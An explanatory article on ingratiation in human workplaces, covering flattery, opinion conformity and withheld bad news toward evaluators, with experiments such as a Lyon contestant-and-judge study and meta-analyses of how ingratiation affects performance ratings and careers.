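# Ingratiation toward evaluators: how people judged by their superiors' approval learn to flatter, agree and hold back bad news

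## What is ingratiation, and how does it differ from other ways of making an impression?

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to win a particular person's liking, usually someone with power over the ingratiator's rewards. Flattering the boss is a common example. Social psychologists began to study ingratiation systematically in the early 1960s. Management researchers followed because so much of working life depends on subjective evaluation, which rests on a person's judgement rather than a countable result such as units sold. The evaluator is the person whose judgement decides the rating, pay or promotion.

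Suppose an analyst has her yearly review on Friday. Her manager alone will write it, and it will determine her bonus. On Tuesday he shows the team a sales forecast that she privately thinks is about 10% too high. After the meeting she tells him that the forecast looks right and that his slides were the clearest she has seen all year. She offers to tidy his spreadsheet over lunch and mentions that she submitted her own regional figures early. People in most offices say things like this every day, and it is surprisingly hard to tell which of them are ingratiation.

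### Goffman and impression management

Ingratiation and the other ways of making an impression are all forms of impression management, which means any attempt, honest or not, to control how others see one. Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, a review of the psychological research, trace scientific interest in the subject to the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, distinguished the expression a person gives, mostly in words, from the expression a person gives off, which others read from manner and face. In one of his examples from Shetland, a crofter's wife serving local dishes to a visitor from the mainland would listen to his polite praise while watching how fast he lifted his fork. In another, neighbours coming to tea put on a warm smile just before they reached the door, and the people inside enjoyed watching them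 do it. Some visitors knew about this and put on the smile a long way from the house.

Goffman thought that people sometimes calculate the effect they make, sometimes calculate without quite noticing, and sometimes just behave as their group or role requires. Leary and Kowalski give the example of employees who, without thinking about it, tuck in their shirts and smile as they enter the boss's office.

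The American social psychologist Edward E. Jones distinguished ingratiation from other ways of making an impression in a 1964 book. Hamilton (1983), in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, quotes his definition of it as "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about how attractive one's personal qualities are. Ingratiation is therefore aimed at a specific person rather than at people in general. Fisher (1982), in *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities*, explains the word "illicitly" with reasoning that Jones later set out with Camille Wortman and that draws on Goffman. People in conversation have an unspoken contract to help each other save face, and the ingratiator uses it to get something later without revealing that aim.

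Jones described several tactics, and the analyst uses all of them in about a minute. Her remark about the slides is flattery, which researchers also call other-enhancement. When she says the forecast looks right, she is showing opinion conformity, which means stating an opinion closer to her manager's than her real one. Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton (2004) note in *Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings* that conformity ranges from simple agreement to arguing the superior's position as one's own. The spreadsheet is a favour, an unrequested task that leaves the manager slightly obliged to her. The aside about her regional figures is what Jones called self-presentation, which means describing oneself in a way that appeals to the target, sometimes by advertising a strength and sometimes by showing modesty.

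### Being liked and looking competent

Researchers have had trouble with that last tactic. In 1982 Jones and Thane Pittman published a wider scheme of five strategies, sorted by the impression a person wants to make, and each strategy can fail in its own way.

| Strategy | How the person wants to look | What the analyst might do | How it can look instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Likeable | Praise the slides | Sycophantic |
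| Self-promotion | Competent | Mention that her figures went in early | Conceited |
| Exemplification | Dedicated, morally worthy | Stay late where her manager will notice | Sanctimonious |
| Intimidation | Dangerous to cross | Hint that she could leave mid-project | All bluster |
| Supplication | In need of help | Say she cannot finish without him | Lazy |

Here the boast about the regional figures no longer counts as ingratiation but as self-promotion. Most later researchers have kept the two apart, and an experiment by Godfrey, Jones and Lord in 1986 shows why. They paired 100 Princeton students with strangers for two 20-minute conversations a week apart. Before the second conversation, they told one member of each pair either to make the other person like them or to come across as extremely competent. Partners of the students who tried to be liked raised their likeability ratings from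 6.55 to 7.35 out of ten and hardly changed their competence ratings. The students who tried to look competent gained almost nothing on competence (5.05 to 5.25) and fell on likeability, from 5.85 to 5.15. However, it is hard to prove one's ability in a chat with a stranger, and a manager who has the regional figures on his desk may take the analyst's boast better.

Ingratiation and self-promotion also form separate patterns in survey answers. Westphal and Stern (2006), in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, surveyed top managers and chief executives at large American companies and used factor analysis to find which answers rose and fell together. Questions about flattery, agreement and favours clustered in one group, and questions about self-presentation in another. So an executive who pays the chief executive many compliments also tends to agree with him and do him favours, while boasting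 varies more or less independently. Kacmar and colleagues, however, count self-promotion as a "self-focused" form of ingratiation. In their sample of 136 full-time employees, each of the four behaviours they studied had its own set of predictors. If that holds up, even flattery and agreement are less of a single behaviour than the executives' answers suggest.

### Persuasion, politeness and sincere praise

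On Tuesday the analyst could instead have said that the forecast was too high because two large customers had not renewed. That would have been rational persuasion, which here means trying to change the manager's mind about the forecast by giving him reasons. It might also have made her look sharp, but only as a by-product.

Politeness is closer to ingratiation, and harder to tell from it. Goffman thought that ordinary social life rests on a "working consensus", in which people hold back some of what they feel and let each other's claims pass for the time being. The Shetland visitor who praises his dinner is keeping to this consensus. He wants only a pleasant evening from the crofter's wife, and he would say the same at any other table. If the analyst tells every colleague who gives a talk that it went well, she is being polite in the same way. A rough test of whether her praise for a manager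 is just politeness is whether she would have said the same to someone with no say over her bonus, or to that manager a week after the review.

Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* defines ingratiation by motive, as any behaviour that could make a person more likeable and that the person performs for that reason. Helping a friend study for an exam is ingratiation if the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car, and plain helpfulness if not. By this standard, even honest praise can be ingratiation. Suppose the analyst really does think the slides were unusually clear, but saves the compliment until Thursday afternoon so that it will be fresh in his mind on Friday. The compliment is sincere, but she conceals her reason for giving it. Checking whether praise is true therefore doesn't reliably identify flatterers, since true praise can be flattery and false praise can be mere good manners.

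The manager hears only the remark and has to guess the motive. Fisher reports the guesses that Jones and Wortman thought a target might make. He may decide that the employee is after something and think less of her than before. If he puts the remark down to habit, because she praises everybody, or to routine, because people always say something nice after a presentation, it will have little effect. He may suppose that she is being kind and does not quite mean it, and like her slightly more. If he believes her, she gains the favor a flatterer hopes for. He can be wrong in either direction, so he may suspect an honest admirer of manipulation and think less of her.

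Vonk writes that much ingratiation is unconscious and that people probably do it a good deal more than they think. This is hard to reconcile with defining ingratiation as strategic and designed. A definition based on motive can still work if people can have motives they don't notice, but then the analyst herself may be unable to say why she waited until Thursday.

### Jones's dilemma

Jones saw that the conditions that make ingratiation tempting also make it easy to suspect. The more the analyst depends on her manager, the more she stands to gain by pleasing him and the more reason he has to discount what she says. Hamilton defines dependence as a person's reliance on one particular target for the rewards they want, so it shrinks when several superiors could supply them. If three managers could each award her a bonus, the analyst would need any one of them less, and her praise of any one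 would look less calculated.

Failed ingratiation can also harm the flatterer. Jones wrote, in a passage that Hamilton quotes, that a transparent flatterer "loses ground and suffers from the attempt". Targets can respond with hostility, mistrust or avoidance.

Hamilton's own experiment bears on the part of the argument about suspicion. He gave students written conversations in which someone used flattery, opinion conformity or self-enhancement, each with a short introduction. One version of the introduction made ingratiation likely by describing a dependent, manipulative subordinate and a powerful superior who was open to influence. The other reversed these features. Students found the same conversations more coherent after the first version, which suggests that readers expect servile behaviour from people in that position. Since the introductions differed in many features at once, the experiment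 can't show how much of the effect was due to dependence alone.

Research on company boards describes a closely related dilemma. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016) uses the name "ingratiator's dilemma" for the problem that high-status people are the most attractive targets for ingratiation and also the hardest to win over. Status and dependence often go together, but not always. The analyst, for example, depends far more on her own manager than on the chief executive.

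People get around the problem by making their flattery appear to have another motive. Mays (2010) describes seven ways of doing this that Stern and Westphal identified, partly from interviews with 42 managers and chief executives. One is to phrase a compliment as a request for advice, such as "How were you able to close that deal so successfully?" Another is to argue for a while before giving in, so that the agreement looks like a change of mind. An executive can also praise the boss to the boss's friends, expecting him to hear about it, or begin by saying that the compliment will probably embarrass him. If the analyst had asked her manager how he made his slides so clear, she would have given him the same compliment and looked like someone who wanted to learn.

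### Gaining a reward and avoiding a punishment

Jones also sorted ingratiation by its purpose. Acquisitive ingratiation is meant to obtain something, such as the analyst's bonus. Protective ingratiation is meant to head off harm. If the analyst had missed a deadline the month before and feared a poor rating, the same praise would be protective. Jones's third purpose, which later writers mention less, is to win the target's respect or approval for its own sake.

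Acquisitive and protective ingratiation use the same tactics, so an observer usually cannot tell them apart by listening. The distinction matters more when people withhold information, as the analyst did with her doubts about the forecast, because keeping bad news from a superior is often a way of staying out of trouble.

### How researchers measure it

Ingratiation depends on private motives, so every method of measuring it is indirect. The easiest is to ask people about themselves. In 1991, Kumar and Beyerlein published a widely used questionnaire with sections for flattery, opinion conformity, favours and self-presentation. Later researchers gave it to managers, clerical staff, members of professional bodies and working students, and the answers did not divide clearly into those four categories. Self-reports also miss whatever people are ashamed to admit or have never noticed in themselves.

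Westphal and Stern asked managers thirteen questions about their conduct toward their chief executive, such as how often in the past year they had complimented his insight on a strategic issue. They also put reworded versions of nine of these questions to the chief executives. Across 416 pairs the two sides agreed closely, with an overall kappa of .83 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement). The managers were evidently fairly open about their behavior, but their motives are less clear, because four of the questions count *not* challenging the chief executive as ingratiation. A manager who thought the strategy was sound would score the same on those four as one who kept his doubts to himself. Only one question asks outright about expressing agreement without fully sharing the view.

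As a second check, Westphal and Stern studied 226 managers who also sat on another company's board. They compared the managers' ingratiation toward their own chief executive with their ingratiation toward the other company's, as directors there reported it two years later. The correlation was .42, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means the two do not rise and fall together. Managers who ingratiated themselves with one chief executive tended to do so with the other, with many exceptions, though a correlation does not show that one behavior causes the other.

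Asking only the superior has a different weakness, because superiors can report only the ingratiation they noticed. Hamilton cites a 1967 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which bystanders were more alert to insincerity than the people it was aimed at. A co-worker may therefore be a better witness than the manager, although a co-worker who wants the same bonus is unlikely to be neutral.

In the laboratory, researchers can supply the motive for ingratiation, so they don't have to guess why someone is being charming. Vonk describes two usual designs. In one, researchers tell participants to make someone like them and record what they do. In the other, they expose participants to an ingratiating actor and compare their reactions with those of people who meet an ordinary actor or only watch. These experiments are less realistic, however. Participants are mostly strangers who will not meet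 again, and Hamilton complained that experimenters had offered one to three dollars, or some course credit, as the prize. He also thought it telling that people ingratiated themselves for so little.

Researchers combine such different studies through meta-analysis, which averages their results into one estimate, usually giving larger studies more weight. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, the best known on ingratiation, covers 69 studies. Pooling studies evens out chance differences between them, but if most of them involve strangers and small stakes, the average mainly reflects those conditions.

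## How do people come to please the person who judges them?

Jones treated ingratiation as a choice people make when someone else controls what they want. He said the choice depends on how much the reward is worth, how likely the attempt is to work and how legitimate it feels. In the doctoral thesis *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, Tulips (1977) explains all three factors and argues that one is unnecessary.

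### Jones's three conditions

The value of the reward depends on how much the analyst wants the bonus, whether only her manager can give it to her, and how much he could hurt her if the attempt went wrong.

An employee who flatters her manager has to estimate her own chance of success, and she may be wrong. She has to guess whether he enjoys compliments, and then whether enjoying them will lead him to give her a bonus. Tulips gives the example of a suitor whose compliment delights a woman, but she comes to think of him as a charming old gentleman and goes out with someone else.

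Legitimacy is how justified the behaviour feels. Most people think ingratiation is a bit seedy, but circumstances can excuse it. In Tulips's example, an explorer who saves his life by flattering his captors' chief probably won't agonize over his insincerity later. The analyst may feel fine about praising the slides, which were good, but uneasy about endorsing the forecast.

Tulips thought that Jones did not need this third condition. Guilt is a cost like any other, so one can subtract it from the value of the reward. On that view the analyst's choice comes down to a sum:

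net gain = (rise in her chance of the bonus × value of the bonus) − (risk that he sees through her × cost if he does) − discomfort

Suppose a bonus is worth $1,000 to an employee, and agreeing with her boss about a forecast would raise her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of $100. She sees a 5% risk that he will notice the flattery, which would lose her goodwill worth $400, an expected loss of $20. She would also pay $50 to avoid feeling like a toady. Agreeing leaves her $30 better off on balance, so she agrees. If she minded feeling like a toady twice as much, agreeing would leave her $20 worse off, and she would keep quiet.

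However, Tulips also reports Jones's view that people can often convince themselves that they are not ingratiating themselves. If so, the analyst can reduce her discomfort by deciding that the forecast is probably about right, and a larger bonus gives her more reason to decide that.

### Status, discretion and unclear standards

The obvious way to win someone over is to make a good impression. In 1962 Jones, Kenneth Gergen and Keith Davis told some women to be honest about themselves with a male interviewer and others to try to impress him, and the second group described themselves more favourably. Rank complicates this. In 1963 Jones, Gergen and Robert Jones paired men of different status at a naval training programme and told some to get on well with their partner and others to describe themselves accurately. Each man wrote his self-description without having seen his partner's.

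Junior men trying to please a senior described themselves less favourably than juniors who were only trying to be accurate. They did this only on qualities they considered important, which were probably the ones that counted in the hierarchy. The researchers interpreted this as indirect flattery, since a junior who plays down his own leadership makes the senior's look better. Seniors who wanted to get on with a junior also became more modest, but mainly about less important qualities, where modesty wouldn't weaken their authority.

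Gergen and Taylor (1969), in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, varied each pair's goal. When the goal was productivity, low-status participants presented themselves more positively. When it was solidarity, they were self-deprecating. They seem to have worked out what the situation called for and adjusted their behavior to fit, rather than being modest by habit.

The researchers in the naval study told people to be pleasing, so the study didn't show when people would choose to be. Jones, Gergen, Peter Gumpert and John Thibaut studied that question in 1965. As Hamilton describes their reasoning, a worker who has mastered the task and knows how the boss will judge it has little need for charm. A worker who lacks the ability, or can't tell what the boss is looking for, has no reliable way to earn a good evaluation through the work and may try to influence the boss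 by other means. The researchers put participants in the role of subordinates awaiting a superior's evaluation, and varied how well they could do the task and how clear the criteria were. Incompetence and unclear criteria both led to more ingratiation. Participants also ingratiated themselves more with superiors who seemed open to influence.

The finding about unclear criteria matters most in ordinary offices, where few people know exactly what counts as a good year's work. Kacmar and colleagues cite David Ralston's 1985 explanation that employees with ill-defined jobs don't trust their own judgement of whether they have done enough to earn the reward, so they use ingratiation as a kind of insurance.

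Openness to influence is different from discretion, the power to decide who gets the reward. A manager may have complete control of the bonuses and still be impossible to charm. In Jones's terms, discretion makes a manager more worth pleasing, and openness makes the attempt more likely to work. Kauffman and Steiner tested discretion in 1968 and found that superiors who had it were the target of more ingratiation, although Hamilton warns that interactions and confounding effects complicate the result.

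The chance of success also affects which tactic people choose. Lloyd Stires and Jones (1969) told participants that an interviewer would pick them for either a well-paid job as an assistant or a badly paid clerical one. Some believed the interviewer knew that the choice was his. Others believed he thought a coin toss would settle it, though his stated preference actually would. Participants were more modest with the interviewer who knew. Tulips's explanation is that a man who knows his own power will be on the lookout for people trying to impress him, so bragging is riskier. Gergen and Barbara Wishnov (1965) found that people who expected to meet their partner again described themselves more modestly than people who did not. The researchers had predicted the reverse, but a partner who will see you again has time to find out that you exaggerated.

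### Three contestants and a judge

These experiments show when people ingratiate more or less, but not how far they will go. *Ingratiation: Experimental Evidence* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014) measured how far people will go in conforming their opinions, with 500 engineering and business students in Lyon.

Each session began with a questionnaire. Students rated a naive painting and a piece of reggae from 1 to 100, and used the same scale to rate their support for a carbon tax and for legal status for illegal immigrants. They also rated from 1 to 10 how much each answer mattered to them. The researchers promised anonymity and told the students that their answers would come up again, without saying how.

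The researchers then formed groups of four, each with three contestants and a judge. At the start of each round, the contestants learned the judge's opinion on one of the four topics. They answered two general-knowledge questions and saw their own scores. Each could then privately change the opinion they had given earlier. The judge could look up the contestants' scores and opinions for free, and had to give 10 points to one contestant and 5 to each of the others. The judge earned a flat 12 points, and so had no financial reason to prefer anyone. Judges knew that contestants could change their opinions but not whether they had. The groups changed after each of the 12 rounds, so nobody could form friendships or owe favors.

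Robin and colleagues summarized each choice with an ingratiation index:

ingratiation index = (initial distance − final distance) / initial distance

Suppose a contestant rates the carbon tax at 30 and then learns that the judge rated it at 80. If she changes her answer to 60, she cuts the distance between them from 50 to 20, and her index is (50 − 20) / 50, or 0.6. Copying the judge's 80 would score 1, and sticking to 30 would score 0. Overshooting to 100 would also score 0.6, and contestants overshot in 274 of the 2,511 choices that the researchers analysed. The average excludes contestants who agreed with the judge from the start, because they had no distance to close, and those who moved further from the judge's rating.

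The mean index was 0.42. When contestants disagreed with the judge, they moved closer to the judge's opinion in 57% of cases, including the 11% of cases where they matched it exactly. They kept their own opinion in 37% and moved further away in 6%.

Some of this probably had nothing to do with the money. A student with no strong view on reggae may reconsider on hearing that someone else loves it, or may like agreeing with people. To separate these motives from strategy, Robin and colleagues ran a random condition, which awarded the 10 points by chance. Contestants still learned the judge's opinion and could change their own, but gained nothing by doing so. The mean index fell to 0.19, and contestants moved closer to the judge's opinion in 32% of cases.

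| | Judge chose the winner | Chance chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ingratiation index | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Moved toward the judge | 57% | 32% |
| Kept the same distance | 37% | 60% |
| Moved away | 6% | 8% |
| Matched the judge exactly | 11% | 5% |

So a little over half of the average movement was strategic, and the rest would have happened anyway. This split is approximate because it assumes that the effects of the two motives add up, but a contestant who would have moved most of the way toward the judge without a financial incentive has little room to move further when offered one.

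The prize was also tiny, an extra 5 points or about 28 euro cents. If reporting tastes closer to the judge's raised a contestant's chance of winning from one in three to one in two, it was worth less than five cents. Contestants who misreported their taste in music for so little can't have minded much about doing it. They guessed correctly that many judges would favour people who agreed with them.

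The theory behind the experiment is very close to Tulips's. Robin and colleagues subtract a moral cost from the contestant's expected payoff, and assume this cost rises with how much the opinion matters to her. As they predicted, each extra point of importance on the ten-point scale made a contestant about 2.7 percentage points less likely to move toward the judge. However, the effect was almost the same, at 2.6 points, in the random condition, where contestants had nothing to gain by being insincere. People with strong opinions may mind saying something else, or they may just be surer of what they think.

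Contestants were about 12 percentage points more likely to shift their views on immigration than on music, which is surprising because people might be expected to hold political views more firmly than tastes in art. Only those more conservative than the judge shifted on immigration. The researchers suggest that this was protective ingratiation by contestants who feared being punished for an unwelcome view. They also consider that conservatives may mind less about changing a stated opinion. The same one-sided pattern appeared when the winner was chosen at random, so fear of losing points can't be the whole explanation.

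Contestants who did badly in the quiz moved slightly further than those who did well, which fits the 1965 finding about incompetence. They needed the judge's favour more, but they may also have felt more entitled to it if they thought they had drawn unlucky questions.

### Pleasing without meaning to

Almost half of the movement in Lyon remained when there was no reward to aim for, so people may please their evaluators without intending to.

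People may come to please an evaluator through operant conditioning, in which a reward that follows a behaviour makes it more frequent, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Verplanck, in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, applied the idea to two people talking and reported that rewarding people for stating opinions made them do it more often. A manager can brighten when an analyst agrees with him without meaning to teach her anything, and she can start agreeing more often without planning to or noticing. But Verplanck rewarded the stating of opinions in general, so it is a further step to conclude that people learn to agree with whoever rewards them.

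Chester Insko and Robert Cialdini proposed a less mechanical explanation in 1969. When an interviewer says "good" after an answer, he reveals what he thinks, and people move toward the views of an interviewer they like. *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes* tested the first step. Participants judged an interviewer to be relatively favourable himself if he rewarded favourable answers and relatively unfavourable if he rewarded unfavourable ones, whatever the researchers had told them about him beforehand. If Insko and Cialdini are right, the analyst learns what her manager believes and could put it into words, but she may not notice why she has started to believe it too. She should also be harder to sway if she dislikes him, whereas simple conditioning would work either way.

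Vonk describes Jones's idea that ingratiation can lead to an "autistic conspiracy". "Autistic" here has an older psychological meaning, guided by wishes more than by facts. The ingratiator wants something and the target enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to look closely at the conversation, and both come away thinking that they get on well. The idea is plausible, but people who fit it would sincerely deny it in a questionnaire.

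Some people work on their own feelings before they flatter, which puts them between the deliberate flatterer and the one who doesn't realize he is flattering. In *Psyched-up to Suck-up*, Westphal and Shani surveyed corporate directors before and after they met high-status colleagues. According to the University of Michigan, where both worked, some directors prepared for a meeting by thinking about what they had in common with the colleague and avoiding thoughts of their differences. Their liking and admiration for the colleague rose sharply just before the meeting. The colleagues rated these directors as highly likeable, and the directors were more likely to win board appointments and seats on influential committees, such as the one that sets executive pay.

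A director who thinks before a meeting about what he has in common with the other person means the compliments he then pays. If he is being strategic, it is in choosing what to think about beforehand. Westphal calls the successful directors strategic, but people also think about common ground before a meeting because they are nervous or already like the person. A survey can show that the thoughts came before the liking, but not why the director had them.

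### Learning and selection

The examples so far involve learning, in the broad sense that a person changes what they say because of who is judging. An organization can also fill up with agreeable people through selection, even if nobody changes. Suppose that half of a firm's analysts flatter their managers and half never do, that both halves are equally able, and that managers promote flatterers at twice the rate. Two-thirds of the people on the next rung will be flatterers. If the same thing happens at each later promotion, the share will be four-fifths on the rung above and eight-ninths on the one after that. The doubled rate is invented, but any steady preference for flatterers would raise their share. The broader term approval-based selection covers both learning and selection, and means any process that keeps or strengthens behaviour because a judge liked it.

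Selection doesn't depend on motive either. A manager who promotes people he finds agreeable will promote both sincere and calculating admirers, and the sincere ones may do better because they have nothing to hide.

It does need people who differ in a lasting way, and the Lyon contestants did. Each topic came up three times, and on the music question they moved toward the judge half the time on average. If everyone had been equally likely to move each time, about 12.5% would never have moved and 12.5% would have moved all three times. In fact, 26.5% never did and 26.5% always did. Part of this must come from how strongly each student felt about that piece of reggae, but some people seem more inclined than others to move toward the judge.

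Psychologists have been less successful at saying which people ingratiate themselves. The most obvious candidate trait is Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Kauffman and Steiner found that, when the superior had discretion over the reward, people who scored high on it were more aware of ingratiation as an option and used it more. Jones, Gergen and Davis found in 1962 that it had no effect on how women presented themselves, though Tulips doubts the quality of their scale. Hamilton argues that people who closely monitor how they come across are better at recognizing an opportunity to ingratiate themselves. Appelbaum and Hughes (1998), in *Ingratiation as a Political Tactic*, add locus of control, how far people think their own actions decide what happens to them.

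Kacmar and colleagues note that studies of these traits conflict, with some finding a relationship and others none. In their own sample, self-esteem, need for power, job involvement and shyness explained differences in ingratiation beyond those explained by employees' situations, such as how clear their role was and how well they got on with their boss. Jones also suspected that men were more willing than women to distort how they presented themselves. Researchers were slow to check, since most early experiments used pairs of a single sex. In Lyon, men and women did not differ reliably when the judge controlled the money.

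Changing the judge helps to tell learning from selection, because someone who has learned to please one manager should adjust to the next, while someone who was always agreeable should stay that way. The Lyon experiment shows adjustment most clearly. Some students played both with a judge choosing and with chance choosing, and nobody could lose their place for disagreeing. The students' ingratiation did not change noticeably over the 12 rounds, however, which suggests that they already knew what to do when they arrived. Westphal and Stern's managers, who tended to treat two different chief executives alike, seem to have had more settled habits.

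The directors who won board seats may have learned over their careers to think warm thoughts before an important meeting, or boards may have picked people who did so naturally.

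## How much does ingratiation raise ratings and advance careers?

How quickly flatterers fill the upper ranks of a firm depends on how strongly managers favour them. Researchers usually measure this favouritism as the correlation between how much employees ingratiate themselves and how highly their superiors rate them. The most useful estimate for supervisors' ratings at work is about 0.17, which is weak. But if ingratiation causes the higher ratings, an employee who does a lot of it is almost twice as likely to get a top rating as one who does little.

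### Two meta-analyses

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on liking. Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003), in *Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes*, studied ingratiation along with other ways of influencing people at work. They reported each correlation both as measured and after correcting for measurement error.

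| Outcome | Raw correlation with ingratiation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewers' ratings | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Supervisors' performance ratings | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Pay and promotion | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Gordon's "small" effect and a corrected 0.60 look very different, partly because the researchers counted different things. Gordon followed Jones's older usage and included self-presentation, some of which is boasting, while Higgins and colleagues put self-promotion in its own category. Boasting often makes people less likeable, so including it tends to lower the average. Gordon also combined flattery of superiors, equals and subordinates, and included judgements by both targets and bystanders. Higgins and colleagues looked only at work outcomes.

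Gordon used a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. Higgins and colleagues allowed the true effect to vary across settings. This choice usually affects the margin of error more than the average. If flattery works well in some offices and not at all in others, a fixed-effects analysis understates the margin of error.

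The gap between the raw and corrected columns comes from noise in the measurements. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt estimated in 1996 that when two supervisors rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.52. Noise hides part of any relationship, so researchers often divide it out:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the ingratiation measure)

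If the ingratiation questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.82, which would be fairly typical, the corrected correlation would be 0.17 / √(0.52 × 0.82), or 0.26. Pay needs less correction because payroll records are almost exact.

The corrected figure estimates how closely ingratiation would track a perfectly reliable rating, but real ratings aren't perfectly reliable. The analyst's bonus depends on the rating her manager actually writes on Friday, so the raw figure is a better guide to how much flattery helps her. The correction also suits this subject poorly because it treats any difference between two supervisors' views of an employee as random error. If the analyst flatters only her own manager and he rates her higher for it, his rating will differ from a second manager's because of the flattery. Correcting with the 0.52 then treats part of the effect as noise and inflates the result.

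### What a correlation of 0.17 means for one employee

Suppose that the raw correlation of 0.17 is entirely causal and that both ingratiation and ratings are normally distributed. The analyst ingratiates herself one standard deviation more than average, which is more than about 84% of her colleagues do. Her expected rating is 0.17 standard deviations above average. Ratings among people who flatter as much as she does still vary almost as much as ratings overall, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.17²), or 0.985.

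The top 10% of ratings begins 1.28 standard deviations above the average. An analyst who ingratiates herself one standard deviation more than average has to beat her expected rating by 1.11 standard deviations to get there, and about 13% of people like her will. A colleague who ingratiates himself one standard deviation less than average has to beat his expected rating by 1.45, and about 7% of people like him will.

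A correlation that explains only about 3% of the variation in ratings makes a more ingratiating employee nearly twice as likely as a less ingratiating one to reach the top tenth. The relative gap is wider for the top 1% of ratings, where their chances are 1.4% and 0.6%. A firm that promotes only its highest-rated people could therefore end up with noticeably more flatterers at the top, even if flattery barely affects the average employee's review.

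The correlation of 0.09 for pay and promotion gives about 12% against 8%. Ingratiation probably affects careers less than ratings because a rating is only one influence on a career. A manager who likes the analyst still can't promote her if nobody above her leaves. The interview figure of 0.41 would give a much larger gap, 17% against 3%, but later research has not supported an effect that large.

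### Does newer research change the estimate?

Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015. They divided tactics into other-focused ones, such as flattery, agreement and favours, and self-focused ones, such as self-promotion. The other-focused category also includes bargaining and appeals to higher authority, so it is a little broader than ingratiation.

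The newer studies leave the raw correlation between other-focused tactics and performance ratings close to the 0.17 that Higgins and colleagues found. The combined figure is higher, at 0.23 (0.25 after correction), with a small margin of error, but one sample contributed 3,725 of the 4,113 people in the four samples. In the other three samples, with 388 people, the raw correlation was 0.15 (0.28 after correction). In those three, the supervisor whom employees were trying to please also gave the rating, as in the analyst's case.

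The link appears weaker in interviews, where Peck and Levashina found a raw correlation of 0.13 between other-focused tactics and interviewers' ratings. They also cite a 2014 review that found the same correlation in structured interviews, where employers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers the same way. Such interviews leave less room for charm, which may explain part of the drop from 0.41. A 2009 meta-analysis by Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found a correlation of 0.47 for impression management in interviews, but that figure combines flattery with other tactics.

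Peck and Levashina's search was also narrow. They looked for the phrase "impression management" in nine journals, so they could easily have missed studies that used only the word "ingratiation". Even so, it is hard to have much confidence in the 2003 interview figure. The evidence supports a range from 0.13 to 0.41, with the newer results at the bottom.

The averages also hide wide differences between studies. Peck and Levashina report 80% credibility intervals, the ranges that should contain the true effect in eight settings out of ten. For other-focused tactics in interviews, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.37 around a corrected average of 0.17. If the true effects follow a bell curve, flattering the interviewer does nothing or backfires in about one setting in seven. Gordon found that the effect depended on the tactic, how transparent it was, who was judging and where the researchers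 collected the data. An average is therefore of little help to an employee deciding whether to compliment a particular manager.

Laboratory studies don't consistently find larger effects than field studies. Higgins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 in the laboratory and 0.21 in the field, across all outcomes together. In Peck and Levashina's interview studies, other-focused tactics worked slightly better in the field (0.15 against 0.12, both raw) and self-focused tactics slightly better in the laboratory (0.19 against 0.14). Experience seems to matter more. Impression management of all kinds had a corrected correlation of 0.36 with interview ratings for people already in the labour market and 0.15 for students, although the two groups used it about equally often. Peck and Levashina suggest that impression management is a skill people learn. Job candidates also have more to gain than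 students, and some of their tactics may convey real experience that students don't have.

### Boasting to interviewers and to supervisors

Higgins and colleagues found in 2003 that self-promotion helped people with interviewers and hurt them with supervisors. Peck and Levashina also found that it helped in interviews, where self-focused tactics had a raw correlation of 0.17 with ratings, compared with 0.13 for other-focused ones. They found less harm with supervisors than Higgins and colleagues did. When the tactics were aimed at the supervisor who gave the rating, the raw correlation was 0.03, close to zero.

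Their explanation is that an interviewer knows little about a candidate beyond a CV and half an hour's conversation, so a confident account of past successes adds useful information. A supervisor has watched the employee work for months. He learns nothing new from a boast that matches what he has seen, and one that doesn't match makes the employee look arrogant or dishonest. The analyst's aside about her regional figures may not help her if her manager already knows when they came in.

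A manager with forty staff in three cities may depend on what they tell him about themselves, which makes him more like an interviewer. This may be one reason the effect of self-focused tactics on performance ratings varies so much between studies, with an 80% credibility interval from −0.17 to 0.52.

### From flattery to liking to ratings

Gordon's finding that ingratiation affects liking more than evaluations fits a model that Sandy Wayne and colleagues tested in the 1990s. In the model, flattery and favours make a supervisor like an employee, since people tend to like those who seem to like them, and the supervisor then rates the employee's work more generously.

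Wayne and Gerald Ferris tested this in 1990, in a laboratory and among bank employees. In the laboratory, 96 undergraduates each supervised a subordinate whose behaviour the researchers controlled. The subordinate used a lot of impression management or a little, and worked well, moderately or badly. The students then rated how much they liked the subordinate, how well the subordinate had performed and how good their working relationship was. Wayne and Ferris also asked 84 bank employees how often they used such tactics, and asked their supervisors for the same three ratings. Both sets of results broadly supported the model. Tactics aimed at the supervisor worked by making the supervisor like the subordinate more, while self-promotion had a negligible effect on liking.

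In 1995 Wayne and Robert Liden followed 111 pairs of supervisors and subordinates for about six months. Again, impression management affected ratings indirectly. Supervisors liked subordinates who used it on them and thought them more similar to themselves, and they gave higher ratings to people they saw as similar.

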